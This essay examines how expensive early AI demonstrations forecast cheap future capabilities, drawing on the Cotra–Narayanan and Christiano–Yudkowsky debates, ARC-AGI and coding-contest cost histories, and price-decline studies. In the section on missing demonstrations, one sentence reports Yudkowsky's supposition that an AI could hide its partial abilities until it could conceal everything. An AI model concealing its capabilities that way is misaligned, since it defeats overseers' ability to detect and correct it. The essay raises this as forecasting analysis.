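# What Crude, Costly Demonstrations Tell Us About Future Dangerous AI Capabilities

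## What a crude demonstration is evidence for

A crude demonstration, or inefficient proof of concept, is an AI system's first success at a task by a method too expensive, unreliable or dependent on human help for practical use. The task may be harmless, such as solving a puzzle that no program had solved before, or dangerous, such as writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw in software. Governments, companies and forecasters look to such successes for early warning of what AI will soon do cheaply and often. These successes are hard to interpret because some led to everyday tools within a year or two, while others, such as those in self-driving cars, took far longer.

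In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, discussed a warning of this kind. Narayanan held that AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as booking a trip) improve only as fast as they can learn inside real organisations. Cotra thought that training on games, code and simulations might carry over to messier work. To find out early, she suggested a "sneak peek at the future": a small engineering team would build an agent reliable enough to do the shopping or plan a wedding, but too slow and expensive to sell because it triple-checks everything. Narayanan replied that such an agent would be "super convincing", and added, "I don't think cost barriers will remain significant for long." When Cotra asked how the experiment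 would turn out if someone ran it immediately, he said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computation without new ideas could make agents reliable.

The two agreed about what a reliable but expensive agent would prove, but disagreed about whether anyone could build one. That agreement is valuable. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Cotra said it is hard to find indicators that come early enough to act on and that sceptics cannot dismiss as unrealistic. She named Narayanan as someone whose change of mind would carry weight with the public. A costly preview is attractive because spending more money can reveal a capability earlier, which leaves more time to act.

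### Price, success rate and human help

Cotra's imagined agent was crude only in that it was expensive and slow. Most of the expense of such an agent would be inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model rather than to train it. Developers usually charge for it by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of a word long. An agent might complete every purchase correctly and still cost $200 where a human assistant would cost $20.

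A demonstration can also be crude because it rarely works. The success rate is the share of independent attempts at a task that succeed. A model that charges $2 an attempt and succeeds once in a hundred tries also costs $200 for each success, on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a paper on the economics of language models, has the general form. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts up to the first success is 1/p, and therefore

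cost per success = c / p.

When p is zero, the cost per success is infinite because no number of attempts will produce one. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a success rate of 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and reaching 95% takes 299 attempts.

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, and a published average can hide that they aren't. A 1% success rate over a hundred tasks may mean that the model solves each task once in a hundred tries, or that it solves one task every time and the other 99 never, in which case more attempts don't help. *Cost-of-Pass* avoids this ambiguity by defining the quantity separately for each problem.

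Someone also has to find the one success among the failures. An automatic checker, a program that determines whether an attempt succeeded without human judgment, does this for almost nothing. If an expert has to inspect each attempt for $50 instead, each $2 attempt costs $52, and the cost per success rises from $200 to $5,200. Failures that do damage also add to the cost, and a couple wouldn't let an agent book 99 wrong venues to get the right one. Narayanan drew this distinction between harmless and damaging failures when he found AI research tools, which only produce a report, more useful than shopping agents, whose mistakes cost money.

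Human help is the hardest of these to price. If a person does an hour of routine set-up, their wage is added to c. But a person may also do a step the system can't, such as choosing where to look for a security flaw or noticing that the agent has taken a wrong turn. Without that person, p may be zero, in which case the assisted system's cost per success can't be used to estimate the unassisted system's. Narayanan's concession to Cotra covered an agent that was already reliable, not one that fails most of the time or needs rescuing.

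### From one success to a forecast

To get from a crude demonstration to the forecast that the capability will soon be cheap and reliable, a forecaster needs four premises:

1. The success is real.
2. Its inefficiency is of a kind that shrinks.
3. It shrinks soon.
4. What shrinks in the test also shrinks in the world.

The premises multiply. Someone who gives each of them an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole chain about 41%. (The capability may still arrive by some other route, so this is a floor on the forecast.)

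An apparent success can be false for mundane reasons. The answer may have been in the model's training data, the checker may have accepted a wrong answer, or the demonstrators may have done more of the work than they disclosed. An outside group can usually settle whether the success was real by repeating the result, but the other premises are harder to settle.

There is a good technical reason to expect the high price of a demonstration to fall. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) describes techniques that improve a trained model's performance by using more computation each time it runs. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that ten times more inference compute often helps as much as three to ten times more compute in the main phase of training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from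 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, gives an example. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, a model with a tenth of the training compute matched a larger one by using 1.6 million tokens, compared with the larger model's roughly 111,000. Anyone who paid for about fourteen times as many tokens saw early what the next, larger model would do for less money.

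However, MIRI notes that this trade-off has a limit, because for a given amount of training, more inference compute stops helping beyond a certain point. Narayanan's doubt about agents amounts to a claim that inference compute stops helping before agents become reliable. If he was right, no budget could have produced Cotra's preview in 2025, and an agent that failed half the time was no evidence that more money would make it reliable.

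The history of engineering gives a second reason to expect shrinkage. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a survey of past inventions, Korzekwa (2022) reports that the first version is almost always terrible. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to send a message of a few hundred characters and failed for good after three weeks. The first aircraft to fly the Atlantic non-stop crash-landed in Ireland. Korzekwa's explanation is that inventors racing for a milestone maximize the one or two qualities they need, such as the aircraft's range, and sacrifice the rest. That leaves many easy improvements for whoever comes next. After the first laser in 1960, the highest available intensity of artificial light doubled about every six months for over fifteen years, compared with about once a decade before 1945. Korzekwa says these are impressions, and puts the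 chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong at roughly 50%.

Cotra herself told 80,000 Hours that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, consistently overestimate real-world performance because they are cleaner and more contained than the real world. Narayanan proposed testing this by developing some real-world capability mostly in a laboratory, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, and seeing whether it still works outside. The gap may be narrower for harmful uses. Hospitals and banks adopt a new tool only when regulators and cautious managers allow it, but Cotra pointed out that illegitimate users don't need that permission.

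### How long until it is cheap

The word "soon" needs a number. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price, at a given date, of reaching a stated level of performance on a stated task. Suppose it starts at C₀ and falls r-fold each year, so that after t years it is C₀ / r^t. Setting this equal to a target price C∗ and solving for t gives

t = ln(C₀ / C∗) / ln(r).

| Starting price as a multiple of the target | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 30 |
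|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 1,000 | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |

The time a capability takes to reach the target price grows with the logarithm of its starting price, so doubling the starting price adds less than four months if prices fall tenfold a year. An error in r, the factor by which prices fall each year, can change the forecast far more. A capability that is a thousand times too expensive is three years away at r = 10 and about ten years away at r = 2. Measured rates vary widely between tasks, so a forecaster can't assume that the rate for one task applies to another.

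When the demonstration is unreliable as well as expensive, the same formula works for cost per success. If each year the price of an attempt falls threefold and the success rate doubles, cost per success falls sixfold a year. But the success rate cannot go above 100%, and once it gets close, only a lower price can reduce cost per success much further.

The target price also depends on the buyer. A household might pay $20 for an agent's work, while an intelligence service might pay $1 million for a single working exploit and would already find a $100,000 demonstration cheap. A dangerous capability can therefore matter long before it is a viable product, starting with the buyers who have the most money.

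### How much one success should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. In its odds form,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / chance of the evidence if it is false).

A crude demonstration is stronger evidence that a capability will be cheap and reliable within two years if the demonstration was unlikely to appear otherwise. Suppose a forecaster starts by giving this hypothesis a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the demonstration had an 80% chance of appearing by now if the hypothesis is true. If it had a 20% chance of appearing when the hypothesis is false, the likelihood ratio is 4, the new odds are 1 to 1, and the forecast rises to 50%. If it had a 60% chance of appearing when the hypothesis is false, the ratio is 1.33, the new odds are 1 to 3, and the forecast rises only to 25%.

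That likelihood depends heavily on how hard people tried. Suppose that today's model succeeds once in a thousand attempts in the slow world and once in twenty in the fast world. A success within three attempts is then about 48 times as likely in the fast world, and should raise a 20% forecast of that world to 92%. If the team allowed itself a thousand attempts, a success was nearly certain in the fast world and 63% likely in the slow one. The ratio is then only about 1.6, and the forecast rises to 28%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a report of a success is of limited use to a forecaster if it leaves out the number of attempts. Attempts at other tasks matter too, because a laboratory that tries fifty hard problems and announces the one it solved had fifty chances to get a success.

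### Weak versions and strong ones

Narayanan trusted a costly preview because he expected prices to fall. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what their designers intend, had given a more general argument in a 2018 essay called *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" is the passage from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. Christiano expected it to be gradual enough that world output would double over some four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already change the world almost as fast. He added that if designers badly want some property, they will build it as early as they can and accept higher cost or lower speed. On this account, the first version of a valuable capability is slow and expensive because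 its designers didn't wait until they could make it cheaply.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, answered the essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then debated Christiano live. They disagreed less about whether precursors exist than about how useful they are. Yudkowsky granted that one can nearly always find a precursor in hindsight, but denied that a design with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these were not aircraft that flew 80% slower. He knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, added little to existing AI technology yet broke the trend in playing strength.

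He also objected to the word "before" in Christiano's argument, because it suggests five years but would be equally true of five days. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this in his account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, with an imagined AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces only a paper in a third-tier journal, but a later year, when it goes from 66 to 200, changes everything. Almost nobody could have noticed that the growth rate was constant.

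In reply, Christiano proposed tracking how fast the compute needed for a task falls, because almost all tasks, he said, can at first be done only with lots of compute and later with less. He explained surprises such as AlphaGo by saying that progress is easier where few have spent much money, and he expected the industry to have spent trillions by the time AI is transformative. The two also disagreed about OpenAI's coding model Codex, a crude demonstration that was then new. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano called it a radically better demo than anything before it but still not useful, and predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants". A few years later, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that various chief executives were saying AI wrote 90% of their companies' code.

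The historical record fits Christiano's view better. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) defines a discontinuity as an advance that lifts some measure of progress well above the extrapolated trend, and calls the base rate of large discontinuities across all technologies extremely low. The nuclear bomb is the great exception, and Korzekwa offers a plausible reason. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce material, so its engineers solved the practical problems before they tested anything. He infers that a multi-billion-dollar state effort in AI might also skip the weak first version.

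Even if Christiano is entirely right, his argument supports only the claim that strong versions have weak predecessors. A forecaster judging a crude demonstration needs the converse, that weak versions have strong successors, and this does not follow. Suppose that ten out of a hundred feeble prototypes grow into important technologies. Every important technology then had a feeble prototype, as Christiano would expect, but a feeble prototype had only a one in ten chance of becoming important. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, called a mistake closely related to inferring the converse the "first-step fallacy".

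Historical lists make it easy to make this mistake. Korzekwa chose his examples from candidates for dramatic breakthroughs, a limitation he acknowledges, so the terrible first versions on his list are ones that later improved. A fair test would start from first versions as people saw them at the time, including those since forgotten, and count how many improved and how fast. In Bayes' rule, the continuity argument provides the 80%, the chance of seeing a crude demonstration if the fast world is real. It doesn't help us decide whether the chance of seeing one if the fast world is not real is 20% or 60%.

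### When no demonstration appears

The continuity argument is more directly useful when no crude demonstration has appeared. If strong capabilities nearly always have crude forerunners, the lack of one is evidence against a strong version arriving soon. With the same figures as before, a 20% forecast falls to about 6% if the demonstration had a 20% chance of appearing in the slow world, and to 11% if it had a 60% chance. In the second case, the absence of a demonstration moves the forecast further than a successful one would have.

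This holds only if people looked. If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail 300 times in a row only about one time in twenty. At $10 an attempt, each success would then cost more than about $1,000 on average. This bound applies only to that model with those tools. Ten careless attempts would establish almost nothing, because a useful bound requires many attempts and good elicitation, which means drawing more performance from an existing model through prompting, tools, larger budgets or light further training.

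Silence may also mean that a company has the result but hasn't published it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she would like developers to report their highest internal test scores every three months, because they tend to publish scores only when they release a product. Yudkowsky raised the possibility that an AI able to hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait until it could hide everything, so observers would never see the partial demonstration they were counting on.

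Narayanan took a more mundane view, telling Cotra that if no early warning comes, the most likely reason is that people weren't doing enough of the right kinds of measurement. That applies to his own doubts about agents. He and Cotra discussed the expensive, triple-checking agent as an experiment that someone should run, so not having seen one work was much weaker evidence than a well-funded attempt that failed would have been.

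## Puzzles and programming contests: costly results that became cheap

Nobody had run Cotra's experiment for agents, but in December 2024 OpenAI ran a similar one for abstract puzzles, spending far more on each answer than any customer would pay. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI-1, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by making objects fall to the bottom. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds for this, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test. Among language models, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024.

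OpenAI submitted an unreleased preview of o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 hidden puzzles with six samples (separate attempts) per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples. The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens. At $80 per million tokens, the rate ARC Prize now applies, it cost $456,000, or $4,560 a puzzle. The smaller run cost about $27 a puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 a puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

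Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the difference in price came entirely from the number of samples. The extra $453,000 bought about twelve more solved puzzles, at roughly $38,000 each. The extra samples helped so little because some puzzles were harder for o3 than others. If o3 had the same chance on every puzzle and always selected a correct answer when it generated one, its 75.7% score with six samples would imply a 21% success rate per sample, and 1,024 samples would have solved every puzzle. On the puzzles it still missed, o3 either had almost no chance or generated the correct answer but did not select it.

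Chollet, who wrote the report, nevertheless predicted that the ratio of cost to performance would "likely improve quite dramatically over the next few months and years". He advised readers to plan for such systems to compete with human work fairly soon.

### From $4,560 to two cents

The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 did worse than the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the low effort setting and 53% on medium. A forecaster who checked Chollet's prediction after four months would have concluded that the preview was a stunt.

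Eight months later the prediction looked cautious. In December 2025 ARC Prize measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5% for $11.64 a puzzle. In a note that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, it called this a roughly 390-fold gain in efficiency in one year. The cheapest comparable result of 2026 belongs to DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 31 July. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists it at 89.0% for $0.02 a puzzle. That is about 200,000 times cheaper than the preview, after a little over 19 months, and 250 times cheaper than a person. (On a test of 100 puzzles, differences of two or three points between these scores may be chance.)

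A drop from $4,560 to $5 is a 912-fold fall. The time-to-target formula gives 4.2 years for this if prices fall fivefold a year and 3.0 years if they fall tenfold. The price fell below $5 between December 2025 and the end of July 2026. Even if it took until the end of July, the price fell about seventyfold a year, much faster than the average for AI capabilities.

Most of the first year's fall in cost came from using fewer tokens. At $80 per million tokens, $11.64 buys about 146,000, fewer than the preview used in three samples. OpenAI charged about twice that rate for GPT-5.2 Pro, so the newer model used roughly as many billed tokens as one of the preview's samples. The preview had needed 1,024 samples to do the same.

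### How far to trust the comparison

ARC Prize had to estimate the $4,560 because OpenAI never sold the preview. It has revised the estimate more than once, using the prices of other OpenAI models. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an early figure of $6,677 for the smaller configuration on 400 public puzzles, or $60 per million tokens. At that rate, the 1,024-sample run cost about $3,400 a puzzle. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the far higher price of a model called o1-pro, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the next version of the test, gives $20,000 a puzzle. The present figure dates from December 2025. The price fell between 290-fold and 1,700-fold in the first year, depending on the estimate, so it fell very fast whichever one is right.

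OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and that the o3 it later released was a different model without that direct training. The December result therefore reflected both a huge budget and specialised training. When ARC Prize published the score, it had not tested a version without that training, so we can't tell how well the model would have done with the budget alone.

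Developers also had good reason to keep practising, since by the end of 2025 all four major American laboratories were reporting ARC scores when they released models (ARC Prize, 2025). The same review reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours ARC uses, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. ARC Prize inferred that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training, though it couldn't tell whether Google intended this or how much it helped.

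A developer can have a model practice by inventing new puzzles in the same style, solving them, checking the solutions and training on the ones that work, millions of times over. The price per puzzle leaves out the cost of that training. The two-cent price is accurate for ARC puzzles, but the 200,000-fold fall probably overstates how much cheaper it has become to solve an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

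A forecaster in December 2024 also had evidence of falling costs that did not depend on o3. ARC Prize mentioned in the same announcement that a large ensemble of low-budget entries to its public contest could score 81% on a hidden set. Cheap methods were already close to the score that had cost OpenAI hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a correct forecast should be credited partly to that evidence.

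### Harder puzzles

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle, and people now needed minutes to solve one. The Decoder, a news site, reported that at launch o3 on its low setting scored 4% at a cost of about $200 a puzzle, while a human panel solved every puzzle for about $17 each. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* treats scores below 5% as noise.

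| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Price per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54% | $31 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4% | $0.04 |

A small company, Poetiq, produced the crude demonstration here by wrapping Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop, a program that asks the model for a solution, gives it feedback and asks for a better one. The loop raised the score from 31% to 54% but increased the price almost fortyfold. Within eight months, DeepSeek's model scored higher for about one eight-hundredth of that price.

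The rest of the gap also closed quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in that year's contest, which requires entries to run offline on limited hardware. The winner scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. One contestant, Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard by running a compressed open-weight model for twelve hours on four L4 graphics processors. These rent for around a dollar an hour each, so a run over the whole test costs about $50.

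ARC Prize changed the format in March 2026, partly to keep models from benefiting from practice. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions or stated goal. The scoring rewards finishing in few moves. If a person finishes a level in h moves and the model takes a moves, the model earns (h / a)², so a model that needs 100 moves where a person needs 10 earns 1%. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Models of that generation were good at the grid puzzles but showed almost none of that skill in the games.

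The test conditions caused part of the failure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting GPT-5.6 keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. In September 2026 its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of the two runs at about $26,000 and $19,000 respectively, or roughly $470 and $340 for each of the 55 games. Setting the model to think harder made it cheaper to run. In the standard set-up, the medium setting cost $48,000 and scored only 38.6%, because the model made more aimless moves.

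Cheap versions followed within three months. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours, which costs tens of dollars. This comparison is looser than the others because contestants built their systems specifically for these games, which ARC Prize does not allow on its official leaderboard, and faced a different set of hidden games. It does not show that general skill at unfamiliar games became a thousand times cheaper in one autumn.

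High scores may also be weak evidence of how well a model does other work. GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, in the set-up that preserves reasoning. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported both the score and users' complaints about the model's faults.

### AlphaCode and its successors

Programming contests are an earlier case. A contest problem describes a task in words and gives a few example inputs with the correct outputs. Contestants write a program, and the organisers run it on hidden tests. In February 2022 DeepMind announced AlphaCode, which wrote up to a million programs for each problem and discarded the roughly 99% that failed the examples. It then grouped the rest by how they behaved on further inputs, and submitted one program from each of the ten largest groups. AlphaCode placed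 around the middle of the field in simulated entries to ten contests on the site Codeforces.

AlphaCode needed a million drafts to reach the middle of the field, far more than any human contestant would write. According to DeepMind's December 2023 report on AlphaCode 2, the new system needed only about 100 samples to match that result, a 10,000-fold reduction in 22 months. The cost fell by less, since the underlying model was larger and each sample cost more. When DeepMind again allowed up to a million samples, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of problems, against 25% for its predecessor, and did better than an estimated 85% of human entrants.

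OpenAI repeated the exercise in 2024 at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school pupils. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, its 2025 paper, reports that a specially trained model, o1-ioi, scored 213 points under the official limit of 50 submissions per problem, near the middle of the field. When OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. A later model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems within the official limit, though it too chose its submissions from a larger pool of candidates. The relaxed run had roughly indicated what the next model would score under the official limit.

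In September 2025 OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, the main contest for university teams. They solved eleven on the first submission. The best human team solved eleven overall. ARC Prize's 2025 review cites the result as evidence that AI can now reliably automate tasks for which the model has enough background knowledge and a program can check the answer. OpenAI did not publish what the run cost or how many candidate solutions its models generated for each submission, so the result is stronger evidence that the models are skilled than that they are cheap to run.

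### Why many attempts can preview one

Heavy sampling makes small success rates visible. If a model solves a problem with probability p per sample, it needs about 0.69 / p samples for an even chance of at least one success. So p is about 0.00007% if the model needs a million samples, and about 0.7% if it needs a hundred. Someone who watched only single attempts would have seen failure both times and missed this 10,000-fold improvement. They would also have missed that only a further hundredfold rise was needed to bring p to about 70%, where a single attempt usually works.

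Rare successes also help produce the improvement. A developer can let a model attempt a problem many times, use an automatic checker to find the attempts that worked, and train the model on those, which makes similar attempts more likely next time. The developer then repeats the process with harder problems. The process needs some successes to start, but one in a thousand attempts is enough. Frieder's contest entry used a version of this method. His software recorded the agents' runs so that he could train on them afterwards.

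Reasoning models can also do some of the search within a single attempt, by generating an answer, rejecting it and starting again. ARC Prize found a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved in 96 tokens of reasoning, while the heavier Deep Think version used 138,000. A newer model that succeeds in one attempt may therefore be doing some of the search that earlier models spread across many attempts, so price is a better guide to progress than the number of attempts.

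These methods all depend on being able to recognise the right answer. Contest problems come with example tests, and ARC puzzles come with worked pairs on which a solver can test a rule. Without such a check, a system can choose the most common answer among its samples, but it would then miss a correct program that appeared only once in a million samples.

How soon a single system can match the result of heavy sampling also depends on the method that produces the attempts, and on ARC this was slow. In the first ARC contest, in 2020, the best entry scored 20%, but *ARC-AGI-2* reports that the entries together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles. No single system solved half the test until 2024, although the pooled result, a form of heavy sampling, had suggested that one would do so soon. Most of the successful 2020 entries had searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations.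 Such a program doesn't learn from its successes, so its next search is no shorter, whereas a developer can train a language model on its own successes.

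## How fast the price of a fixed AI capability falls

The price of solving an ARC puzzle fell about seventyfold a year, but developers had practised heavily for that test, so the prices of language models as a whole are a better starting point. Companies publish what they charge per token, and outside groups run the same tests on each new model, so we can work out what a given score cost at different dates. The more careful estimates are that this cost falls roughly three- to tenfold a year, though rates for single tasks range from less than twofold to several hundredfold.

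### From a price list to a rate

To measure the price of a fixed capability over time, a researcher picks a test and a score, then records the price of the cheapest model that had reached that score by each date. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of those prices gives the average yearly fall.

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, measured how fast the price of a fixed score fell on six tests. One series tracks the lowest price of matching GPT-4's score of 33% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. In March 2023 only GPT-4 could reach that score, at $37.50 per million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo brought the price down to $15 in November 2023, Gemini 1.5 Flash to $0.13 in May 2024, and Microsoft's small model Phi 4 to $0.12 in December 2024. The first and last prices imply a fall of about 27-fold a year, while Epoch's fitted line gives 40-fold.

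The price dropped 115-fold in the six months to May 2024 and then barely moved for seven months, so measuring either period alone would have given a badly wrong estimate of the long-run rate.

Epoch found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across the six tests. The fastest fall, in the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, was estimated from only four models released within seven months. Epoch noted that the steepest falls were also the most recent, so it was less clear that they would last.

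The bigger problem is measuring price per token. A reasoning model can cost less per token than its predecessor but more per answer, because it writes many more tokens. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI wrote that the earlier data "isn't ideal evidence" for falling costs, because it leaves out reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to developers training for the tests.

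List prices are even less useful when nobody holds performance fixed. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorted models by price and found that the cheapest group halved in price about every 1.1 years, while the most expensive group showed no steady fall. The top group included only models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so any model that fell below that price left the group. The price of what expensive models can do could therefore have fallen rapidly even though the group's prices showed no steady fall.

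### Pricing the whole test

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided the problem of the unit by pricing complete test runs. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used, taken from Epoch's records, by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They took those prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models, for April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA Diamond they had 138 prices covering 93 models. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, they had only 21 prices covering 19 models.

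They then fitted the equation

log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t + error,

where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), a transformation that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₁ measures how much more a better score costs at any one time, and β₂ measures how the price of the same score changes from year to year. If β₂ is −1.67, for example, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

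The main results exclude models that were both worse and more expensive than an earlier model, because a buyer who cared only about the test would not choose them. Among the remaining models, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on practice versions of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school pupils, and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The 90% confidence intervals are wide: 2.4 to 11.5 for GPQA Diamond, 5.3 to 25.9 for the AIME, and 0.7 to 32 for SWE-bench Verified, where the price may even have risen. With all models included, the three rates drop to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

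Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the gap between their rates and Epoch's: they counted the tokens used, they left out the period before April 2024, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and they had almost ten times as many models per test. But counting tokens does not always produce a slow rate, and the choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of unit. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost per task of reaching a given score halved about every two months between 2023 and 2025, a roughly 64-fold drop each year. Reaching GPT-4's score cost about $0.60 a task in June 2023 and $0.0014 two years later.

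### A price index

Economists' standard tool for tracking the price of a product that keeps improving is a hedonic index, which uses a regression to estimate what a product with the same features would have cost at each date. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, built one from weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Holding capability, speed and a few other features constant, they found that the price per token fell 71% a year, or 3.4-fold, between early 2024 and October 2026.

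This rate is slower than those for test runs partly because Zhang and colleagues weighted each model in the index by how much people used it, so expensive models that customers kept buying count heavily. A fixed-capability price follows only the cheapest model that is good enough. The cheapest model matters more than the average one to a forecaster who wants to know when a determined buyer can afford a capability.

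| Estimate | Unit | Yearly fall | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slowest series | Token | 9-fold | 3.1 years |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond | Token | 40-fold | 1.9 years |
| Epoch AI, fastest series | Token | 900-fold | 1.0 year |
| Gundlach and colleagues, AIME | Test run | 11.7-fold | 2.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | Test run | 5.3-fold | 4.1 years |
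| Gundlach and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Test run | 4.7-fold | 4.5 years |
| Zhang and colleagues | Token, quality held constant | 3.4-fold | 5.6 years |

In the marketplace data, nearly all of the fall in prices came from new models that offered more for the same money. Companies rarely cut the price of a model they already sell. Weighted by use, the prices of existing models rose by about 11% a year, because two popular models launched at low prices and then became more expensive. One of them was DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model that solved ARC puzzles for two cents, so that figure may partly reflect an introductory discount. A forecaster who watches the price of the model that gave a crude demonstration may therefore see no change until another model, often from another company, does the same thing for a fraction of the price.

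### Algorithms, hardware and competition

Whether the price will keep falling depends on why it is falling. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate three causes by looking at open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can sell access to such a model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. When that price falls, the cause is better technology, whereas a proprietary model's price may also fall because the profit margin shrinks.

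On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given level of performance from open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year. Computing hardware of a given performance became about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2, which the paper attributes to better algorithms, a broad category including better training data and more efficient model designs. The overall rate of 5.3 is 1.15 times the open-weight rate, and that factor would reflect competition. The same breakdown for the AIME gives 3.3 for algorithms, 1.43 for hardware and 2.5 for competition.

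So algorithms contributed about the same on both tests, and the faster fall on the AIME came from the competition factor. Margins can shrink only until prices reach costs, so that part of the fall can't continue indefinitely. Without it, both tests would show a fall of about 4.6-fold a year. (The competition factor is the least certain of the three, because it is a ratio of two estimates with wide intervals and would also absorb any technical difference between open and proprietary models.)

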